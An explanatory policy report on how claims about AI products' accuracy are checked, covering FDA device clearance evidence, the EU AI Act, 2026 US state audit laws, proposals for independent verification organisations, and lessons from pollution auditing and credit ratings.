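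The FDA publishes a summary for each device, but many summaries leave out basic facts about the test. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 AI devices cleared by 2023, 97% of them through 510(k). Fewer than half of the summaries gave a sample size, and the median among those was 300. Only six devices had a randomised trial. If half of a 300-patient sample had the disease and the software detected 90% of those cases, the 90% figure would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

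Some devices reach the market with no clinical test. In *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, 22.8% of devices had none and relied on their similarity to an earlier device, called a predicate. Another 68.6% had a retrospective test, and 8.6% had a formal clinical trial. If the first device in a chain of predicates had weak evidence, later ones can inherit the weakness, even if each is reasonably close to the one before it.

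Clearance therefore shows only that the FDA accepted a product as comparable to an earlier one for a stated use. It isn't evidence that the product makes fewer errors than a general model or a doctor unless the company tested that and submitted the result. FDA rules treat it as misleading for a company to suggest that 510(k) clearance amounts to official approval.

Updates weaken the link between the test and the product a little further. If the FDA approves a company's plan for future changes, the company can make those changes without a new application. The plan must describe how each change will be tested, but the company does the testing itself.

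### Clinical software that needs no clearance

Many AI tools for doctors never go through this process. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, and the FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. To qualify, a product must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from devices such as heart monitors and laboratory instruments.
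- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to health professionals, not to patients.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The 2026 guidance is more permissive than the version it replaced. The FDA had treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other conditions.

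The hypothetical drug-dosing tool could probably qualify if it showed pharmacists the passages behind each answer. Software that only drafts or stores clinical notes usually falls outside device law because the same 2016 law also excludes many record-keeping and administrative functions. Developers of such tools can therefore sell them to hospitals without showing the FDA any accuracy data, and their claims are subject mainly to advertising law.

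The fourth condition is the weakest part of the exemption because it assumes that a professional who can check a recommendation will do so. A busy pharmacist may stop opening the sources after a hundred correct answers, and nobody has to test for this before the product goes on sale.

### The study of 1,357 devices

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez et al., 2026) looked for clinical trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. The study collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's summaries and searched for results and publications.

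| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on patient outcomes, such as deaths or readmissions | 3 | 0.2% |

Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and 28 trials used a main measure such as diagnostic accuracy rather than an effect on patients' health. Radiology had 1,059 devices but only three linked trials.

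A device without a registered trial may still have accuracy data, because developers usually test on stored records and don't have to register those tests. The earlier study of 691 devices found a sample size in 47% of the summaries, so tests of some kind are far more common than registered trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed companies' internal studies and published studies that weren't registered.

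The study's method could also miss registered trials. The researchers could not read every FDA summary in full, and a company writes its summary before clearance, so the summary may not mention a trial that a hospital starts later. A smaller problem is that the count of 34 may be too high, because the study's own table classifies four of the "prospective" trials as retrospective. The study also has no comparison group of ordinary devices, so it can't show whether AI devices have worse evidence.

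The finding about patient outcomes is a serious concern for claims that these devices improve health, but it matters less for claims about error rates. A company that says its software misses fewer fractures than a rival's needs a sound comparison on X-rays, but doesn't have to show that patients live longer. The low number of registrations matters for both kinds of claim because it leaves room for selective reporting.

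Abulibdeh and colleagues want the FDA to require tests on diverse stored data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and an outcome trial of at least 2,000 patients afterwards. They concede that a product may be obsolete by the time a trial ends. Such a rule would therefore need a way to decide when evidence about one version still applies to the next.

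### The EU's duty to declare accuracy

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring every developer in a category to publish an accuracy figure. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy for their purpose. The developer must state that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The developer must also keep technical documentation that includes dated and signed test reports.

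The Act sets no minimum score and doesn't require a comparison with a rival or a human expert. A developer could comply by declaring 85% accuracy on a suitable test, while advertising that its model makes 40% fewer errors than a competitor's. The advertised claim would fall under the EU's separate advertising rules, which let courts and regulators require a company to produce evidence for its factual claims.

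Whether a product is high-risk depends on its use. The Act lists AI tools that help judges research and interpret the law as high-risk, but the same tool is generally not high-risk when a law firm uses it. Medical software is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it normally does for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The drug-dosing tool could therefore be exempt from FDA review in the United States and still need an outside assessment in the EU.

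Developers of most systems on the Act's list, including the tool for judges, will check their own compliance. For medical devices, a notified body does the checking. This is an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products, and the manufacturer pays it. It can examine the developer's test data, but it must carry out adequate tests itself only if it isn't satisfied with the developer's tests. This is the closest any of these laws comes to independent retesting. National authorities can also demand a developer's documentation and data after a product is on sale.

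None of these duties applies yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They were originally due to start in August 2026 for most listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but the EU amended the Act in 2026 to delay them after technical standards fell behind schedule. A developer that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

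### Three sets of rules compared

| | US advertising law | FDA 510(k) clearance | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| When officials or assessors look at the evidence | After the claim, if they investigate | Before sale | Before sale for medical devices; otherwise only if authorities ask |
| What the developer needs | A reasonable basis for the exact claim | Substantial equivalence to an earlier device | A declared level of accuracy and records of the tests |
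| Who normally runs the test | The developer, or someone whose results it uses | The developer or its contractor | The developer |
| What a buyer can see | Whatever the developer publishes | The FDA's summary | The accuracy figures in the instructions |

Advertising law has the widest reach and fits reliability claims best because it starts from the words the company used. It covers legal research tools as well as medical ones, and comparisons as well as absolute figures. Its weakness is that customers may rely on a claim for years before anyone asks for the evidence. Workado, for example, had advertised its detector since 2022, and the order against it became final in 2025.

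Review before sale avoids that delay, but it covers fewer products, and an FDA reviewer considers whether a device is acceptable for its intended use, not whether every later advertisement for it is true. A legal research tool for law firms needs neither FDA clearance nor a declared accuracy figure under the EU's high-risk rules. If its developer says it makes fewer errors than a general model, a law firm that wants the claim checked before buying will have to test the tool itself or find someone else who has.

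## Who should do the checking, and who should pay?

Buyers can get an outside check from at least six kinds of organisation, and none is best at everything. Who picks and pays the checker may matter more than what kind of organisation it is. In an experiment in India, pollution auditors gave far fewer false passes once factories no longer picked or paid them and other inspectors rechecked their work. Yet the four main American state laws on AI auditing from 2026 all let companies pick their own auditor, and only one requires an audit.

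### Six kinds of checker

| Checker | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Strong in measurement, weaker in each profession | No commercial stake, but open to political pressure | Slow to start, but can then test for years | Taxpayers |
| Academic group | Strong in methods, often in the field too | Usually good, if it discloses funding and advisory work | Months to years | Research funders |
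| Buyer | Knows its own cases best | Good, until it has committed to a product | Weeks to months | Every buyer separately |
| Professional body | Strong in the field | Members may sell AI or fear losing work to it | Slow | Members |
| Commercial testing firm | Strong in testing, and can hire specialists | Developers are often its customers | Days to months | Developers or subscribers |
| Licensed IVO | Depends on the licence | Depends on who picks and pays it | Unknown | Developers, under most proposals |

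Face recognition offers the best example of a government agency checking developers' error rates. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, takes finished software from developers, runs it on photographs they have never seen, and publishes the results by name. A 2019 report covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers and found that many made false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some groups of people as for others. NIST knows who is in each photograph, so nobody has to judge whether a match is correct. An agency that tested legal research tools would have to hire lawyers to grade the answers.

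*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer. Almost none of the evaluation bodies it found could act on their results. None of the 19 jurisdictions outside the EU requires developers of general models to undergo an evaluation.

Academic groups ran the Stanford test of legal research tools and the Michigan test of Epic's sepsis model. They can publish without a vendor's consent, but they choose their own subjects and may publish after many buyers have already bought the product, as happened with Epic's model.

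Buyers can test effects that a developer's accuracy figure doesn't measure. MetroHealth, for example, tested whether an alert based on Epic's model sped up treatment. But one buyer rarely has enough cases to measure a small improvement. Twenty hospitals could together show that an upgrade had cut a note-drafting tool's error rate from 3% to 2% if each checked about 190 notes from each version and all used the same definition of an error. They would need to check somewhat more notes if errors clustered by hospital.

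The American College of Radiology, a professional body, runs a registry called Assess-AI. Radiology departments send it their AI tools' results, which it compares with the radiologists' own reports. This shows how the tools perform in ordinary use, which a one-off test can't do. However, a radiologist who saw the AI's answer first may have repeated its mistake, and the comparison would then count the two as agreeing.

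Commercial firms check models the fastest. Artificial Analysis had scores for Claude Fable 5.1 before Anthropic released it. But commercial firms often need developers' money or cooperation. Vals AI, for example, lets legal vendors withdraw before it publishes. Licensed IVOs are supposed to combine the speed of commercial firms with official standards, but no state has a working programme yet. Connecticut's starts in October 2027, and California has until January 2028 to write its criteria.

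### The plan for medical assurance laboratories

The most ambitious plan for checking medical AI came from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include hospitals, universities and technology companies such as Microsoft and Google. In a December 2023 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, several of its leaders and two federal health officials proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories". A laboratory would test a developer's model on patient records the developer had never seen, and publish the results. A small hospital with no data scientists could then read those results instead of running its own test.

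Critics objected that some CHAI members sell or develop medical AI and would help set the tests for smaller competitors. Republican members of Congress took up this concern in 2024. CHAI's draft rules required laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with developers, but those conflicts could remain after disclosure.

There was also the scientific objection that a model's good result at a famous teaching hospital is weak evidence of how it will perform at a rural one. Epic's sepsis model, for example, performed quite differently across nine hospitals in a single network. Several laboratories with different kinds of patients could reduce but not eliminate this problem by reporting their results separately.

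The plan also lost political support. In 2025 the deputy secretary of the US health department publicly distanced the department from CHAI. By then CHAI was putting more effort into guidance for hospitals. It published the guidance that September with the Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals. The two organizations ask hospitals to assess AI tools and monitor them in use. That leaves much of the work with the buyers, including the small hospitals that the laboratories were meant to help.

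### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires certain factories to hire an auditor to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. Their sample had 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supports research on development programmes. In the comparison group, 240 plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

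- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid every auditor a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent agencies repeated a random selection of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, which is mostly dust and soot. The true figure was 59%, so auditors wrongly passed at least 52 of every 100 plants. Many of their readings were just under the limit.

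Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. The cut in pollution matters more to anyone who wants better products and not just better reports. A developer that expects an honest test has more reason to fix errors before the test.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, so it is not evidence that central payment would work without the rechecks. Legal advice is also harder to recheck than pollution, which can be measured again with a second instrument at the same chimney, because two lawyers may honestly disagree about whether an answer is misleading.

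A similar system for AI would not have to be expensive. Suppose developers pay into a fund, the fund assigns testers at random, and one of them grades 500 answers from the hypothetical drug-dosing tool but ignores 20 errors to please the company. If a second tester regrades 50 answers chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 is about 88%. One disagreement could be an honest mistake, so the fund would have to keep records and look for testers whose mistakes usually favour the developer.

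### When companies choose a licensed checker

A government licence does not remove the conflict of interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the US government had designated credit rating agencies, but banks paid those agencies to grade the mortgage securities the banks sold. As Kalkar and colleagues describe, a bank could go to another agency if the first refused to give a security the top grade, AAA. A strict agency therefore lost business. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

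Payment was one cause, and another was that the agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. But an agency that lost nothing by giving a low grade would have had more reason to question its models.

The French company PIP paid TÜV Rheinland, a German firm authorised to certify medical devices, to assess the quality system behind its breast implants. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland had announced its visits in advance, and PIP had hidden the evidence before the auditors arrived. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

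The auditors who inspected the implant maker PIP focused on its procedures and records, which could look perfect whatever was in the implants. An AI auditor could make the same mistake by reviewing a developer's testing policy without testing the model itself.

### What the 2026 state laws require

| Law | Must anyone undergo an audit? | Who approves the auditors? | Does it cover ordinary errors in specialised products? |
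|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | The state's Government Operations Agency | It could, because it does not limit the kinds of risk |
| California AB 1405 | No, but only registered auditors may do certain audits from 2029 | The same agency keeps the register | Probably only if the audit concerns compliance with state law |
| Connecticut pilot | No | The Department of Consumer Protection | Yes, if an approved IVO chooses to cover them |
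| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028, for the largest developers | Nobody | No, only catastrophic risk |

California enacted its two laws on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for designating IVOs by 1 January 2028. An IVO can accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This stops the company from directly buying a favorable result, but it can still take its next contract to a more lenient IVO, which is also the problem with credit ratings.

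An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission on AI standards, according to California State Assembly staff, but the final law does not. The law also states that publishing criteria does not mean endorsing any AI system. Developers may be tempted to omit that disclaimer from their advertising. Fathom, a group that promotes IVOs, sponsored the bill, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*.

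Under the companion law, as summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California from 2029 without joining a public register. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If the register uses the same definition, an ordinary accuracy test of a legal research tool would not count as a covered audit.

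AB 1405 also bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have extended the ban to 12 months after the audit. The shorter ban is much weaker, because an auditor who hopes to work for the company after the audit still has a reason to be lenient.

Connecticut's pilot is the most relevant to specialised products. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five IVOs to check AI models against standards for preventing injury, property damage, privacy harms "and other harms". Each applicant proposes which harms it will cover, how much risk is acceptable and how it will measure it. An IVO could therefore offer to check dosing tools for dangerous errors. But two IVOs could set different limits for the same kind of tool, and a developer could choose the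 more lenient one.

A company that passes can use the result as evidence if someone sues it for an injury or property damage that the check covered. The company can't use the result against the state's attorney general, and it can't use it at all if it misled the IVO or behaved recklessly. The IVO must reassess a model after a material change, including a change in its training data or intended use. The pilot ends in March 2031.

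Illinois has the only compulsory audit. The state General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it complies. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

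The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping control. Wrong doses from a hospital tool would not count, even if they killed 60 patients over a year.

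Even this narrow duty was politically difficult. New York passed a similar audit requirement and then removed it after months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), a report from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Under two federal proposals from 2026, licensed IVOs would assess the most advanced models, but again only for catastrophic risk.

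### A common fund and a check in the place of use

Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes companies pay for verification without letting them choose the verifier. An oversight body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs. A separately governed fund administrator would collect fees from companies on a sliding scale, choose an IVO for each job and pay it.

To bid for a job, an IVO would submit its test plan. The administrator would first reject bidders that lacked the necessary expertise or security, then compare the prices of the rest. If several IVOs qualified, the administrator would rotate the work among them or run a competition. A company could object to an IVO that had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not pick the replacement. The IVO would be paid as it completed agreed stages of the work, such as collecting the data and delivering the final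 report.

Kalkar and colleagues would not pay an IVO more for finding more failures. Gujarat's bonus is compatible with this rule because it rewarded accuracy, whatever the result. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original IVO could veto.

Their model for collecting the money is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. Those companies must pay its fees by law. Their contrasting example is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust for the board and can't take that money back, but the board still depends on Meta for more.

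A licence would cover a specified type of work, so an IVO qualified to assess AI tutors in classrooms could not automatically test cybersecurity products. The oversight body would inspect a random selection of each IVO's work, along with high-stakes jobs and any that attracted credible complaints. It could order new tests at the IVO's expense or withdraw the licence. IVOs also could not sell advice to the companies they check. American law has imposed a similar rule on financial auditors since 2002.

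Most of the 2026 laws and bills focus on general models. Kalkar and colleagues argue that an IVO should instead verify a particular system in a particular setting, because the same model can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. For example, if a model both drafts emails and screens job applicants, only the screening may need an outside check. The IVO would state in its finding the version, the users, the connected data and tools, and who makes the final decision. The finding would not apply to other customers or uses.

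This approach suits reliability claims well, because a pass for the model inside the drug-dosing tool would be of little use to a hospital whose staff leave out patients' weights. But if 200 hospitals bought the tool, verifying it separately at each one would be far too expensive. It would be more practical to verify it in a few typical settings and ask each hospital to confirm that its own setting is similar.

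The proposal is also far from ready. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the oversight body, the fund administrator and the certification of evaluators do not yet exist or have no authority over IVOs. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and two also work for Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company, so organisations like theirs could gain from a law that funds evaluations. That is a reason to read the proposal carefully, but the history of credit ratings and the Gujarat experiment support its central idea.

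### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to "embedding" independent evaluators in their companies, with access similar to an employee's, to examine models before release. Anthropic then announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture to build an evaluation practice. Anthropic and Accenture had already formed a joint business group in December 2025 to bring Claude to large organisations. Accenture could do careful work, but it has an obvious commercial interest in Claude's success.

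The arrangement soon led to a dispute over what the evaluators could publish. Kalkar and colleagues cite an October Reuters report about it and warn that such disputes threaten the evaluators' independence. They also call Anthropic's promise of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" too vague. The terms can improve, as METR's did when Anthropic gave up its veto, but a company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it.

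Embedded evaluators can see things no customer could, but their job is to look for severe risks in general models. A law firm therefore can't learn from their work how often a research tool built on one of those models gets the law wrong.

### Should outside audits be compulsory?

Cost is the most obvious objection, because a large company can afford an audit that would ruin a small competitor. But checking one product's error rate takes far less work than the company-wide audits that Brundage and colleagues propose. Testing the dosing tool and one rival on 500 questions would produce 1,000 answers. If two pharmacists each spent ten minutes on every answer, the grading would take about 330 hours and cost about $33,000 at $100 an hour. A sliding fee would help the smallest firms further, though larger companies would have to cover the difference.

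There are also few qualified evaluators, and many of them share social and professional circles with the staff of the companies they assess. If every developer suddenly needed an audit, unqualified firms would start offering them. Kalkar and colleagues propose phasing in the requirements and testing evaluators on cases with known answers, ideally without telling them which cases are tests. The shortage is probably less severe for specialised products, because many pharmacists can recognise a wrong dose, while few people can assess whether a model might escape control.

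Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Auditors who must produce hundreds of reports have good reason to turn the work into a checklist, and companies will learn to pass it. Brundage and colleagues propose an official "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Rechecking a sample of the answers, as in Gujarat, would be a more direct remedy, because it can reveal answers that the auditor graded wrongly even when the report looks tidy.

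Audits could also delay improvements. Kalkar and colleagues note that the leading laboratories release a model about every two months on average, so a six-month audit would describe an old product. A regulator could allow an update and require a retest soon afterwards, at least where errors are easy to reverse. Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings expire when the system changes significantly.

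A retest could take less than two weeks. Checking the old and new versions of the note-drafting tool on 6,300 recordings might be enough to rule out a small rise in its error rate, and ten full-time reviewers could finish in that time at three minutes a note.

The replies are weakest on capture, where an industry gains control of the system meant to check it. Compulsory audits would give companies a stronger reason to influence the standards, and large companies can send more people to standards meetings. SB 813 requires California's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues would let companies give technical advice but not vote on who gets the work, and would have different bodies write the rules, apply them and settle disputes. That would make capture harder, but the same companies could still lobby the legislature that created those bodies.

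Finally, some people argue that buyers' own tests and the threat of lawsuits are enough. Hospitals and large law firms are experienced customers that know their needs better than any regulator does. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. This argument is strongest when the buyer can easily spot errors. For example, a lawyer can look up citations and stop paying for a tool that invents them.

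The case for leaving checks to developers and their customers is weaker when the harm falls on someone else or is hard to trace. A patient who gets a wrong dose may never learn that software suggested it, and the developer can blame the pharmacist who accepted the suggestion. Small buyers can't afford large tests, and large buyers rarely publish theirs, so each new customer has to repeat the work. Kalkar and colleagues accept that a developer's own tests are sometimes enough, and want lawmakers to require outside checks based on how severe and reversible the harm could be. Under that rule, a dosing tool would probably need an outside check, while a tool that drafts a law firm's newsletter would not.
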